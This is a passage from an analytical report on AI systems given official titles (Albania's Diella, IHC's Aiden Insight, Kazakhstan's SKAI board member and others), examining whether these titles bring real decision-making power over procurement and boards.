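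In September, Rama linked Diella to this ambition when he promised incorruptible tenders. The script for the avatar's address to parliament described it as having "no personal ambitions or interests", as quoted by Charter97 (2026). The session ended after 25 minutes. Opposition members boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes, according to Fortune.

A month later Rama announced 83 AI assistants for members of parliament, according to a timeline on the anonymous website ODINT. His party holds 83 seats, so he presumably meant them only for its members, one each. Surprisingly, there are no reports of anyone receiving one, though the government may be testing some quietly. An assistant that summarises debates and drafts questions would be fairly easy to build with existing language models, and would not need a new procurement law or links between dozens of state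 databases.

In February 2026, the World Governments Summit in Dubai chose Diella from more than 1,500 entries for an award for forward-looking government innovation, as Shehu (2026) reported in *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania*. In the same article, the IT specialist Besmir Semanaj repeated his earlier doubts and said there was still no public evidence that Diella had become an autonomous decision maker.

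### How the promise shrank

In spring 2025 Rama wanted to take humans out of nearly every stage of procurement. By August 2026 he was saying only that Diella would eventually help to monitor state purchases and evaluate tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). On 2 November he scaled back the role further. Presenting a reform of the civil service, he described Diella as a helper that would "take on a part of the work" and bring the administration closer to people, Telegraf reported.

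The starting date has also slipped. According to an October 2026 headline from the Albanian broadcaster Abc News, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* (2026), economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj said that the use of AI in procurement would begin that autumn. The government's Media and Information Agency reports in *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* that she was aiming for autumn of the following year, which would be 2027 if she was speaking in 2026.

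The later date is more plausible. In November, Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement and said, "Today we are ready to start work" on the new electronic system (Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*). A system that the government is about to start building in November can't run 95% of procurement by the end of December.

Rama now claims less power for Diella than he did when he appointed it, although people who expect titles to lead to delegation would predict the opposite. The Constitutional Court's ruling that the virtual minister is only a tool may have encouraged the cautious language of November, but it can't have started the change, since Rama was already describing Diella as a future helper in August. The difficulty of building the system and the attention the title attracted probably both contributed. A year of questions from journalists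 and a court case had made it harder for a prime minister to say that "the machine decides".

Even a smaller promised role could give Diella more power than it has now. If officials have never received a ranking from Diella, they can't have got into the habit of following one. Even a modest assistant in the procurement offices would make that habit possible.

### A tender from start to finish

Suppose Albania's education ministry wants to buy 40 school buses. The table shows who decides at each step and where software could be used. The third column lists the uses of AI that the 2024 amendments allow, according to Brojka, and the last column lists the jobs Rama described for Diella in November 2026.

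| Step | Who decides | AI use allowed since 2024 | Job planned for Diella |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market research | Ministry staff, who set a price ceiling | None listed | Helping to calculate the ceiling |
| Specification | Ministry staff | Helping to draft the tender documents | Helping with technical requirements |
| Publication | The ministry | None listed | No details |
| Bids | The companies | Supporting auctions and open supplier lists | Gathering company records from over 40 state registers |
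| Evaluation | A committee of officials | None listed, apart from auctions | Helping to examine and score bids |
| Award | The head of the purchasing body | None listed | None, since humans are to decide |
| Appeal | The Public Procurement Commission, then the courts | Freezing and unfreezing the tender | No details |
| Contract monitoring | Ministry staff | Checking how the supplier carries out the contract | No details |

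Albania already runs its tenders through an online system, which is ordinary software that publishes notices and receives bids. No documented tender has used AI in any of the ways listed in the last two columns. Rama said Diella was "being prepared" to offer solutions at every step, but he gave details for only some of those steps.

Brojka's list of permitted uses does not include scoring ordinary bids or awarding contracts, though most people who heard that an AI minister would handle tenders probably imagined it choosing the winner. The list may not settle whether AI can do these things, because Brojka also calls the amendments permissive and unspecific, and shortly before his November speech the government approved a bill with further changes to the procurement law. Still, the legislators of 2024 seem to have intended a more modest role for AI.

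Auctions are the only item on the list where software could come close to choosing a winner. In an electronic auction, companies lower their prices in rounds until time runs out. If price is the only criterion and the final offers for each bus are €92,000, €95,000 and €100,000, the system ranks the €92,000 offer first. This only requires sorting the prices, which doesn't take AI. People make the important decisions earlier, when they decide which companies may take part and what kind of bus they have to offer.

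Diella could therefore have more influence by helping to write the specification than by helping to score bids. If the tender documents require an engine that only one manufacturer sells, they determine the result before anyone bids. Suppose Diella drafted a 60-page specification and a busy official approved it after reading the first five pages. Whoever had supplied the draft's template or instructions would then have considerable real authority over the purchase, even if a human committee scored every bid carefully.

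The use planned for appeals involves much less judgment. When a losing company complains, the ministry should not sign the contract until the Commission has ruled on the complaint. Software could freeze the tender as soon as the complaint arrives and release it after the ruling. This would prevent officials from rushing the contract through in the meantime, but the Commission would still decide who was right.

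A procurement specialist whom Brojka interviewed thought that AI could also make evaluation more objective. Evaluators often have to decide whether a company's experience, for example, is "sufficient", which leaves room for favouritism. Software could suggest more precise questions, such as how many similar contracts the company has completed and how many of those it finished late, or replace the evaluators' judgement with a numerical score. The committee would then find it harder to favour a friend's company without leaving evidence. The specialist thought AI could also help monitor contracts by checking deadlines and figures, while humans still judged the quality of the work.

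Rama said in November that 23% of Albanian contracts had a single bidder in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the EU. For those contracts, even a completely unbiased scoring program could only accept or reject the one bid, though it might flag a suspicious price.

Governments elsewhere mostly use AI for more modest tasks in procurement. Brojka cites a 2025 survey by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, in which 54% of the AI tools for procurement supported planning and preparation, and 31% supported the tender itself. Brazil's federal auditors built Alice, a system that looks for signs of fraud in tenders in real time and holds no office. If Rama mainly wanted less corruption in tenders, a system that warned auditors about suspicious ones would have been an easier start than a minister who awarded them all.

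### Several programs under one name

The program that answers questions on e-Albania may never evaluate a bid. Brojka believed, based on public information and her own enquiries, that AKSHI would buy a different AI system for procurement. AKSHI did not answer her questions. She concluded that Rama's talk of Diella running procurement was political communication bordering on public relations.

By November 2026 Rama was also using Diella's name for the planned procurement system, so the name now covers a chatbot, an avatar that gives speeches and software that the government has yet to build. He announced a second virtual assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella in that system, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*.

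This makes it harder to tell whether the appointment has led to delegation. Suppose AKSHI buys a scoring program in 2027, calls it Diella, and officials come to rely on it. They would be relying on a new program, not the software that parliament saw in 2025, though the shared name would make it look as if the virtual minister had taken on more of its role. The government might have bought the program anyway, since the law had allowed for AI in procurement before Diella had a title. The title would still have mattered if the name had kept the project going when it would otherwise have lost its funding.

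In December 2025, experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations, a Berlin think tank, credited Diella's AI ministry with making tender decisions more efficient and impartial, according to Koha, a Kosovo newspaper. They also called Albania's overall compliance with EU procurement standards "problematic", Charter97 reported.

Their praise is hard to reconcile with the government's statements. Diella had held the title for only three months when they gave it. The following August, Rama still described its work on tenders as a future task, and in November he spoke of starting to build the system. The experts may have been thinking of Albania's digital services in general, or they may have assumed from the announcement that Diella was already working on tenders. A single tender in which officials had received Diella's evaluation would be better evidence than the experts' praise or Rama's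 promises.

Diella's most visible role in procurement so far has been promoting the government's reform. When the government introduced the new procurement model in November, it released a video message in which the avatar explained the changes (24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*). The share of public tenders that Diella has decided, which corresponds to Westphal and Zajac's buyback score, is zero on the available evidence.

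Some of the power over contracts may be moving to the Central Purchasing Operator, a specialised state body that can plan and run tenders for the central ministries and others. The new model relies on this operator, and UNOPS, the UN agency that manages projects and purchasing, is advising it. Rama promised in 2025 to take tenders away from the ministries. If he succeeds, it may be because a central office of human buyers has taken them over, which is a common procurement reform and didn't require an AI minister.

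### The investigation of AKSHI

In December 2025 Albania's special court for corruption and organised crime ordered measures against eight people in a case about tenders at AKSHI. They included the agency's director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and her deputy, Hava Delibashi, both of whom the court placed under house arrest. Prosecutors suspect the two of belonging to a criminal group that systematically manipulated the agency's procurement, Tirana Times reported.

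The case covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group chose winners in advance, inflated tender values and steered millions of euros to companies connected to two businessmen, Ergys Agasi and Ermal Beqiraj. They also allege that it threatened competitors and used violence to make them withdraw complaints. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project reported in August 2026 that prosecutors suspected a technology entrepreneur had been kidnapped the year before. His captors allegedly threatened to kill him unless he dropped his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. IntelliNews, which summarised the project's investigation, also mentions alleged cash kickbacks hidden in wine boxes.

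None of this had led to a conviction by September 2026. In April the special court ordered the seizure of assets on "reasonable suspicion" against the people under investigation, according to Alfa Press' *"Wine boxes" filled with 100, 200 and 500 euro banknotes* (2026). That standard is much lower than proof of guilt. The seizures came to more than €40 million, but an appeal court later overturned part of what the prosecutors had asked for. French police arrested Beqiraj in July. In mid-August the director, her deputy and two company owners faced charges, but prosecutors had not indicted anyone, so the case had not gone to trial. Albanian police arrested Agasi on 26 August. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) still described AKSHI as under investigation a year after Diella's appointment.

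IntelliNews reported that Diella's own development was not among the suspect tenders. But if Brojka is right about AKSHI's plans, the agency will have to buy the AI system for procurement, normally through a tender. The government would then depend on AKSHI to run an honest tender for software that is meant to prevent corruption in tenders. AKSHI also reports directly to Rama, according to Anliker, so he is responsible for the virtual minister and also oversees the agency that maintains it.

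A scoring program could not easily have stopped the alleged methods. If a gang frightens competitors away, the favoured company may submit the only serious bid and deserve its high score. If officials have inflated the price ceiling, every bid below it will look acceptable. Some of the AKSHI procedures were classified as state secrets, and it is unclear whether Diella would ever be given such tenders. Software could perhaps have detected that the same companies kept winning or that complaints kept disappearing, but someone outside the agency would have had to receive the warning and be willing to act on it.

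Brojka recommends removing tenders flagged for corruption from a procurement system's training data, so that the system doesn't learn to repeat past favouritism. This is sensible, but it misses corruption that nobody flagged. If a company won a rigged tender and its rival withdrew a complaint under threat, the file would show a winner and no outstanding dispute, and a program might well treat it as an example of a successful purchase.

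When journalists asked about the investigation, Rama said that "we have to wait and see", Koha reported. That is a fair answer about the guilt of the accused but a less satisfactory plan for Diella, because the government can decide who buys and maintains its procurement software without waiting for a verdict.

### The actor who became a minister

Anila Bisha, an Albanian actor with a career of almost 40 years, watched Rama present his cabinet on 11 September 2025. One of the ministers, Diella, was an avatar with her face and voice. "I laughed about it with my family at first," she told DW. People then began calling her "Minister Diella" in public, and when the avatar spoke in parliament, she worried about what it would say.

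According to her court filing, Bisha signed a contract in December 2024 that allowed the use of her image and voice for one year for the assistant on e-Albania. She says nobody told her about the ministerial role. She is suing the Council of Ministers, AKSHI, the private company that helped produce the avatar, and Rama, and is seeking €1 million in moral damages. The government says her claim has no basis.

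Elton Peppo, who teaches law at the University of Tirana, told DW that the case was mainly about personal data. Albanian law treats a person's face and voice as personal data, so using them for longer than the contract allows, or for a different purpose, would be a breach. The result may therefore depend on whether Diella's appointment as a minister counts as a new purpose. The government could say that the avatar was still the public face of the same digital service. Bisha can answer that Diella went from explaining how to get a certificate to speaking for the state.

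The Constitutional Court may have helped Bisha a little by linking the virtual minister to procurement, although it was deciding a different question. Bisha says she agreed to lend her face for another job. The contract's length may also matter. Unless it was renewed, it expired in December 2025, and Diella was still appearing in public after that.

Bisha also asked the administrative court to stop the use of her image and voice until it decided the case. The court scheduled a hearing on that request for 23 February 2026. No ruling on the request or the claim has come to light. In August, IntelliNews reported only her allegations and the government's denial. The avatar appeared in a video message in November, which suggests that the government had not been forced to withdraw it, unless it had changed the avatar's face.

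Bisha's complaint is one of the few documented effects of the title on anyone. She would have had no reason to sue if AKSHI had used her face only for the assistant, and only for a year. The dispute arose from a public announcement and involved no procurement decisions.

### The government's defence

Rama made his case most carefully at the UN General Assembly on 25 September 2026. He said Albania was the first country to bring an AI instrument into the structure of its government, but had not done so "to transfer sovereignty from people to machines". The aim, he said, was to make public services easier to use, procedures more transparent and the state more accountable. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), he said every decision affecting the public must have a legal mandate, a human institution and "a name that can be called to answer" behind it.

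This is a good principle, and it resembles the one the Constitutional Court announced two weeks later. But it is hard to reconcile with the promise of tenders that are 100% free of corruption. An official who has to answer for an award must be free to reject Diella's recommendation when she thinks it is wrong, and she could use that freedom to reject a good recommendation because her cousin has also bid. Rama could have kept the original promise only by removing the official's discretion, and he would then have had nobody to hold accountable when the software made a mistake.

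A government can reduce the conflict by publishing the official's reasons whenever she departs from the recommendation. She would keep her discretion, and her cousin's competitors could see how she had used it. The Albanian government has said that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but as of August 2026, according to IntelliNews, it had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders. It was therefore unclear what an auditor could check. Published reasons would also help only while officials can still judge a bid unaided, a skill that Brojka's specialist feared they could lose.

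Rama also argues that Albanian procurement is already better than its reputation. In his November speech he compared a rigged tender to a failed operation, which makes the news while 60,000 successful operations a year do not. He said that officials negotiated 31% of procurement procedures directly with a company, without first publishing a notice, in 2012, the year before he took office, and 2.4% in 2025. He said small and medium-sized companies won 93% of contracts, compared with 46% in the EU. He also cited a score of 81 out of 100 from SIGMA, a joint programme of the EU and the OECD, which he said was the highest in the region.

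If these figures are right, Albania has made real progress, and critics who treat every tender as a fraud are exaggerating. But Diella can't have contributed much, because the fall from 31% to 2.4% took 13 years, and for most of the last of those years Diella was answering questions on a website. The figures are better evidence that ordinary reforms, such as publishing notices and making companies compete, worked.

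These figures also leave out some of what people worry about. The 2.4% is the share of procedures that went ahead without competition, and if those were the largest, they could account for much of the spending. The share won by small companies is also based on number rather than value, and Rama himself acknowledged that the EU's economy has a different structure. A tender with a published notice and several bids would count as competitive even if someone had chosen the winner beforehand, which prosecutors allege happened at AKSHI.

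The most believable of Rama's plans for Diella, and one of the least ambitious, is to have it gather bidders' paperwork. Companies that bid for public contracts now have to collect certificates from various offices. Under the new system, each company would have a virtual file, and Diella would fill it with information from more than 40 public registers. Diella has reportedly done similar work on e-Albania since 2025, which is some reason to think it could do this. The change might also reduce corruption slightly, because an official can sometimes disqualify a friend's competitor over a missing certificate, and would lose that excuse if the certificates arrived automatically.

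## Whether later seats have carried more power

If titles lead to delegation, AI systems appointed after VITAL should have gained more power than VITAL had, but the record is uneven. Deep Knowledge Ventures announced an equal vote for VITAL in 2014, while ten years later a far larger company in Abu Dhabi gave its AI system a seat with no vote. In 2025 Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund promised its AI board member a vote. That appointment is the best documented of any so far, but no decision is known to have depended on the vote.

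### Aiden Insight, an observer in Abu Dhabi

International Holding Company (IHC) is a conglomerate and the largest listed company in the United Arab Emirates. On 26 February 2024, IHC (2024) announced that an AI system called Aiden Insight would join its board as an observer. The Emirati AI company G42 had built the system with Microsoft. Fortune (2024) put IHC's value at $238 billion and reported the company's promise that the system would analyse decades of business data, along with market trends and economic indicators.

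Aiden has access to more company information than an ordinary chatbot would. IHC told the Abu Dhabi newspaper Aletihad that the system was "deeply integrated with IHC's internal data" (Reddy, 2024, *Aiden Insight plays a stellar role in decision making at IHC*). VITAL worked largely from outside information about biotechnology firms. A director will find it harder to dismiss an adviser that can read the company's own accounts.

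Aiden first took part in a board meeting on 6 May 2024, as what IHC called a "non-voting observer". It makes recommendations at meetings on the company's results. In November 2024, IHC (2024) published some of them, which were to prioritise collecting money owed by customers, improve corporate governance and introduce AI faster in key departments. A competent finance director might have given the same advice about unpaid bills, and the list alone doesn't show that Aiden changed the directors' plans.

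The second version, Aiden Insight 2.0, recommended at the meeting on first-quarter 2025 results that the company invest its capital with discipline and be cautious about its exposure to technology and energy markets. IHC reported that it also recommended integrating Aiden's own insights across IHC's governance processes through the "collaborative ecosystem" of a company called Aleria. Middle East AI News' *IHC confirms AI board observer as strategic cornerstone* says Aleria helped develop the new version. If a human consultant advised a board to make more use of the consultant's own firm, the directors would normally want to know about the connection. There is no evidence that Aleria arranged the recommendation, but it shows why it matters who can change the system.

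IHC changed Aiden's development partner within about fifteen months, but the seat kept its name. A supplier can replace most of what produces Aiden's advice without anyone making a new appointment, whereas the board would have to admit a new person to replace a human observer. The people behind the first version were also close to the board, since IHC's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, chaired G42 too.

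If the directors disagree with Aiden, they can ignore it. IHC could make that harder without giving Aiden a vote, for instance by having the minutes record why the board rejected each recommendation. The plans IHC announced for 2025 included better voice capabilities, closer integration with financial data and advice on entering new markets, which would make Aiden more useful in meetings but no harder to overrule.

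### SKAI's seat in Kazakhstan

Samruk-Kazyna, Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, holds large stakes in companies such as the oil producer KazMunayGas, the uranium miner Kazatomprom and Air Astana. The Kazakh government is its only shareholder, and the prime minister, Olzhas Bektenov, chairs its board. On 2 October 2025 the fund presented SKAI, short for Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence, to President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev at a technology forum in Astana. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) described SKAI as an independent digital board member "with voting rights". Nurlan Zhakupov, who ran the fund, called it "a quantum leap" in which technology and people were starting to make decisions together.

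SKAI uses Alem LLM, a Kazakh language model, and runs on a supercomputer belonging to Kazakhtelecom, one of the fund's companies. Staff loaded it with the board's documents going back to 2008, when the fund was founded. The fund said it would use SKAI at the next board meeting, but only "under a testing regime" (Khodjayev, 2025, *Kazakhstan appoints AI board member to sovereign wealth fund, awards voting rights*).

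The Kazakh government published an unusually detailed account of the first meeting, *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2025). Bektenov stressed that the fund must support domestic manufacturers. SKAI then reported that the fund's purchases from them had reached 721 billion tenge in nine months, up 75% from 411 billion in the same period of 2024. It also forecast that the fund would comfortably exceed its target for the year, partly because of a large order for locomotives. After the meeting, the fund's managers were instructed to increase their support for domestic manufacturers further.

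The percentage is right, but another figure looks wrong. The account gives 7,227 contracts with 497 manufacturers in 2025 and 414 contracts with 516 manufacturers a year earlier. A fund is unlikely to have had more suppliers than contracts unless many suppliers signed jointly. The mistake may have been SKAI's, or a press officer may have dropped a digit. Either way, the system's contribution was a progress report on a policy the chairman had just endorsed, not a change to a decision.

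The fund's later records treat SKAI as a real member. Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, part of its annual report, dates SKAI's election to 26 September 2025, and its attendance table for that year lists SKAI at six of seven meetings. A note attributes all members' absences to "objective reasons". SKAI's absence may have come at the start, before the system was ready.

Someone at the fund probably recorded a vote on SKAI's behalf at least once in 2025, unless "participation" meant only that the system analysed the papers. The board held five meetings in person that year and 16 absentee meetings, in which members vote without gathering. SKAI took part in six meetings, so at least one must have been an absentee meeting, and taking part in one of those normally means returning a vote.

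No vote by SKAI is on public record, however, and it is unclear who casts its votes. The government says that SKAI can generate "recommendations and decisions on each agenda item". A member of staff might copy that output onto a ballot, or the corporate secretary might enter it in the minutes. The wording of the prompt could also affect the output. A human director can object to a leading question, but SKAI might well say yes if asked whether a pipeline was consistent with the fund's strategy, then supply the three strongest reasons to reject the pipeline if asked for those.

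### Whether Kazakh law allows the vote

Kazakhstan's rules on directors look as strict as Delaware's. The board regulations of a Kazakh clearing company, published by the country's stock exchange, KASE, state that "only an individual can be a member of the Board of Directors" and forbid directors to transfer their functions to anyone else. Both rules resemble provisions in the country's general law on joint-stock companies, and Samruk-Kazyna is a joint-stock company.

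The fund also has its own law, so the government may be relying on a special rule. When the government elected a human member, Yerbolat Dossayev, in December 2025, Samruk-Kazyna (2025) published the number of the decree. The equivalent document for SKAI would show what legal basis the government thought it had, but none has been found. Without a special rule, SKAI is legally an adviser, and a ballot marked on its behalf should not count. The ban on transferring functions would also stop a human director from giving SKAI their vote, though the director could read its analysis and vote the same way.

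Other institutions have accepted SKAI's title. On 29 September 2025, KASE's *Composition of Board of Directors of SWF Samruk-Kazyna changed* (2025) reported that the removal of one member had left six people on the board, all of them human. In May 2026, after a new member had joined, KASE's *Composition of SWF Samruk-Kazyna's Board of Directors changed* (2026) gave the number as "eight people". The board had only seven human members then, so the exchange must have counted SKAI as the eighth.

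The fund announced SKAI as an independent member, but Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* lists only four independent directors among the eight members, and all four are human. The same source says that the fund considers a candidate's management experience, education and business reputation, and that members must declare conflicts of interest and abstain where they have one. SKAI has no career to assess, but it may have something like a conflict because it runs on Kazakhtelecom's computers. A human director who depended on Kazakhtelecom that much would probably have to abstain from voting on the company's budget.

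A court may never have to decide whether the vote is valid, because the government is the sole shareholder and there are no outside shareholders to complain that a program helped approve a bad deal. Parliament has not provided a check either. According to Aq Zhaiyq's *«Встал не на те рельсы и поехал в обратную сторону»*, Tokayev said in December 2026 that the fund's managers had obtained a law 15 years earlier that barred deputies from even asking about its activities. In Albania, the opposition was able to challenge the virtual minister in court.

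### How much SKAI's vote could change

The board decides by simple majority. If SKAI's vote does count and all seven humans also vote, a proposal needs five votes to pass, assuming a tie fails. SKAI's vote would then change the outcome only when exactly four humans were in favour. By the same calculation as for VITAL, that would happen about 27% of the time if each human was equally likely to vote yes or no, and about 11% if each had an 80% chance of voting yes.

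The true figure is probably much lower. The government elects every member of the board, including the chairman, who is the prime minister, and an assistant to the president. The board also sends questions to committees before it votes, which gives members time to settle their differences. A 4–3 split against the prime minister's wishes would be very unusual. When the humans agree, they can outvote SKAI. The government can also remove SKAI from the board, as it removed Kanat Sharlapayev, a presidential assistant, the day before it elected SKAI.

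SKAI could have more influence through what the directors read before they vote. A program with access to every earlier decision would help a board that has 79 questions to consider in a year. It might show, for example, that the board rejected a similar project in 2016 and why. But the program would also be learning from the board's bad decisions. In the same speech in December 2026, Tokayev said that the fund had been on the wrong track "from the very beginning" and had gone backwards. If he is right, some of the precedents in SKAI's files are examples of what to avoid, and someone would have to identify them for the program.

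### The fund's other AI systems, and its crisis

Like Diella, SKAI is the name of more than one system. Samruk-Kazyna's *Annual Report 2025* also uses it for AI assistants in areas such as procurement, finance and risk management, and for a platform that collects production data from the fund's companies. Samruk-Kazyna's *Artificial Intelligence as a Strategic Tool* reports that more than 35 of these assistants were already in use, and sets a target of taking up to 70% of decisions "with AI support" within two years as the assistants spread to the fund's companies.

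That target is vague, because a manager who asks an assistant to summarise a contract before signing it has arguably had AI support. But if Samruk-Kazyna is delegating decisions to AI, it is more likely to be doing so in everyday work like this than on the board. A procurement officer who handles dozens of purchases a week has more reason to accept a program's suggestion without reading it than a director who considers four questions at a meeting. None of these assistants needed a board seat, although sharing a name with a board member may have given them some prestige.

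When SKAI appeared, the news agency Fergana asked whether it would help reform the fund or was "simply a publicity stunt". The fund's reputation has since become much worse. On 12 November 2026, Kazakhstan's security service announced that it had detained the fund's head, Zhakupov, and the head of the national railway company on suspicion of corruption (Radio Azattyk, *В Казахстане по подозрению в коррупции задержали главу «Самрук-Казына» и железнодорожной компании*). Zhenis Kassymbek succeeded Zhakupov on 1 December (Kemelova, 2026, *Zhenis Kassymbek Appointed Head of Samruk Kazyna*).

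The government had said that SKAI would reduce "the influence of human factors" in running the fund. The man who introduced it has since been detained as a suspect, but he has not been convicted, and nothing published connects the case to SKAI. It would also be unfair to expect a program that reads board papers to detect bribes that nobody wrote down.

Tokayev's criticism that day was close to Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. He said earlier reforms had been cosmetic, meant to make the fund look attractive, and that managers had deleted missed targets from the plan. He called the boards of the fund's subsidiaries a "sinecure", a job with a salary and little work. He was not talking about SKAI. In separate remarks about AI in general, he warned that it must not turn into "a toy", according to Aq Zhaiyq's *Работу руководства «Самрук-Қазына» проверят до 31 марта 2027 года по поручению Токаева*.

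Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors*, the fund's current list of members, includes both SKAI and Nurlan Baibazarov, who joined in April 2026, so SKAI was still on the board after he arrived. The list still includes Zhakupov, however, so it may be out of date. Tokayev has ordered reforms within a month and a review of the management by 31 March 2027. The new managers could use the reforms and the review to give SKAI a defined role with a published voting record, or to remove it from the board.

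### The UAE's National AI System

The appointment with the widest scope so far is also the hardest to assess. In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, announced that a National AI System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of all federal bodies and state-owned companies, analysing decisions as ministers and directors made them and giving technical advice.

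The system was announced without a vote, so ministers who disagreed with it could presumably proceed anyway. The announcement did not specify which cabinet papers the system would receive, whether it would speak unprompted or only when a minister asked, or who could change its instructions. It also does not show that the system took its place on time. Until the cabinet publishes a decision, minutes or an account of the system's work, it is safer to treat the appointment as a plan.

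If the plan went ahead, the system would advise both state company boards and the cabinet. That breadth could matter more than its lack of a vote, because a single error could mislead several bodies, whereas VITAL could only have misled one small fund. Suppose a state company's board asks the system about future demand for water, receives a forecast that is too high and approves a desalination plant. The cabinet then reviews the project, consults the same system and receives the same forecast. The minutes would show that two bodies had checked the project, but both would have relied on the same mistaken forecast.

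### Other titles

Several companies and one government have given AI systems other titles since 2016, mostly as managers or advisers rather than board members. The organisations publicised the start of each appointment much more than anything that followed, so the current status of most appointments is unknown.

| System and organisation | Date | Title | Vote announced? | Documented act | Status in 2026 |
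|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alicia T., Tieto (Finnish IT company) | 2016 | Member of a business unit's leadership team | Yes | None known | Not known |
| Tang Yu, NetDragon (Chinese games company) | 2022 | Rotating chief executive of a subsidiary | No | None known | Not known |
| Mika, Dictador (rum producer) | 2022 | Robot chief executive | No | Interviews and public appearances | Not known |
| Ion, Romanian government | 2023 | Adviser | No | A staged dialogue with the prime minister | Website down by early 2025 |
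| CoreMate, Kirin (Japanese drinks company) | 2025 | AI executive officer | No | Raising points for executives to discuss | Not known |

Tang Yu and Mika have the highest title in the table, chief executive. A chief executive normally hires people, sets budgets and signs contracts, so a program that did this alone would have far more power than one with a single vote on a board. But Dictador, Mika's company, said that its human executives still made the major decisions. CoreMate has the more modest and believable job of suggesting questions that Kirin's executives may have missed, based on the minutes of past meetings. A program could do this fairly well without having authority over anyone.

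### Whether the seats have gained power

VITAL, Diella, the three systems described above and the five in the table make ten appointments. Three came with an announced vote: VITAL in 2014, Alicia T. in 2016 and SKAI in 2025. Voting seats have not replaced observer seats over time. VITAL, the first appointee, had a vote, while most of the later ones did not, and no AI observer is known to have later received a vote from its board. VITAL went from having a vote to being an observer, at least in name, when Kaminskiy began to describe it that way.

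SKAI is the best evidence for growing formal authority. Deep Knowledge Ventures had only a press release, while Samruk-Kazyna has an election date, an attendance record and a stock exchange that counts SKAI as a person. If the government also has a legal basis for the vote, SKAI has more formal authority than any other AI appointee. But SKAI is only one of ten cases, and the government could appoint it without persuading any other shareholder, so it does not establish a trend.

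The later systems have most clearly advanced in their access to information. Aiden works with IHC's internal data, and SKAI has 17 years of board documents. The language models behind recent systems are also far more capable than the "basic algorithms" of VITAL's first version. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, if a board can judge 60% of proposals for itself, an adviser that understands 30% of them in effect decides 12%, and one that understands 80% decides 32%. An adviser could gain this influence without having a vote. No such change has been documented at IHC or Samruk-Kazyna, but neither publishes the records that would reveal it.

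It is also hard to tell whether the appointments inspired one another. In *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024), the head of a governance consultancy presented VITAL as a forerunner of Aiden, but she was an outside commentator. No appointing body is known to have named an earlier appointment as its model, and most had a reason not to because they wanted to be first at something. Samruk-Kazyna claimed the first digital board member in its region, Romania claimed the world's first AI councillor, and Rama claimed the first AI instrument in the structure of a government.

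It is plausible that Kazakhstan and the UAE imitated earlier appointments. The Kazakh government elected SKAI 15 days after Rama presented Diella, which is too little time to build such a system but enough to decide to give an existing one a seat. The UAE's cabinet announced its AI adviser 16 months after IHC announced Aiden, and IHC's chairman belongs to one of the country's ruling families. Even if both were imitations, the UAE copied a seat without a vote, and Kazakhstan promised a vote that Diella never had.

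Two of the ten titles have apparently lapsed. VITAL was out of use by 2019, and Ion's website stopped responding. Two others, Diella and SKAI, were still in place at some point in 2026. The other six are uncertain, so the share that has lapsed could be anywhere from 20% to 80%. It is hard to find out what became of Alicia T. or Tang Yu, which fits the publicity view's prediction that titles would fade without an announcement. But it would be just as hard if they were still doing routine work that journalists didn't cover.

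### What the announced cases leave out

These ten cases are a biased sample, because an appointment has to make news before anyone can count it. A company that wants attention will choose a striking title and issue a press release, but one that wants its directors to follow a program's risk scores has little reason to tell anyone, and may want to avoid lawsuits or informing competitors. The sample therefore probably contains too many stunts and too little real delegation. It can't show what share of the world's boards rely heavily on AI.

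The bias may also work in the opposite direction, making modest observer's seats look more durable than they are. Organisations that gave a program such a seat, found it useless and dropped it within a month may never have announced it.

The appointing organisations are also unusual. In Albania, Kazakhstan and the UAE, a powerful leader could make the appointment without much negotiation. Westphal and Zajac's findings on powerful chief executives suggest that a gap between title and practice is likely in such places. A company whose directors had to justify an AI member to sceptical shareholders might publicise it less and define its powers more carefully. It might also buy the software without giving it a board seat.

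## Whether a title changes how far people defer to a machine

The ten appointments can't show what a title does by itself, because each organisation chose the software, the sponsor and the publicity along with the title. An experiment can isolate the title's effect by giving people the same work under different labels. No known experiment has given procurement officials a ranking attributed to a minister, or directors a forecast attributed to a fellow director. In the closest one, managers were told that an AI employee had drafted the documents they were checking.

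### An AI tool or an AI employee

Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, surveyed 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom said their organisation already listed AI agents on a chart of its staff or workflow. In the experiment that followed, 813 managers had 20 minutes to check up to five job descriptions or budget reports. According to the trial's registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*, the experiment took place in January 2026 and all the managers saw the same drafts with the same planted errors.

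Only the introduction differed between groups. One group read that they had used an AI tool to write the drafts. Another read that the drafts came from ALEX-3, an AI employee that reported to them and appeared on their department's organizational chart. A third read that a human employee named Alex had written the drafts.

Across the whole sample, the AI employee label had no detectable effect on how well managers checked for errors, whether they asked for a second reviewer or whom they held responsible. But it seemed to worsen checking among managers whose own companies listed AI agents on their organization charts. Wiles and colleagues scored checking from 0 to 1, combining the share of real errors a manager caught with the share of her corrections that were right. In this subgroup, the average score was 0.44 when the AI was labeled a tool and about 0.37 when it was labeled an employee,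 or 16% lower.

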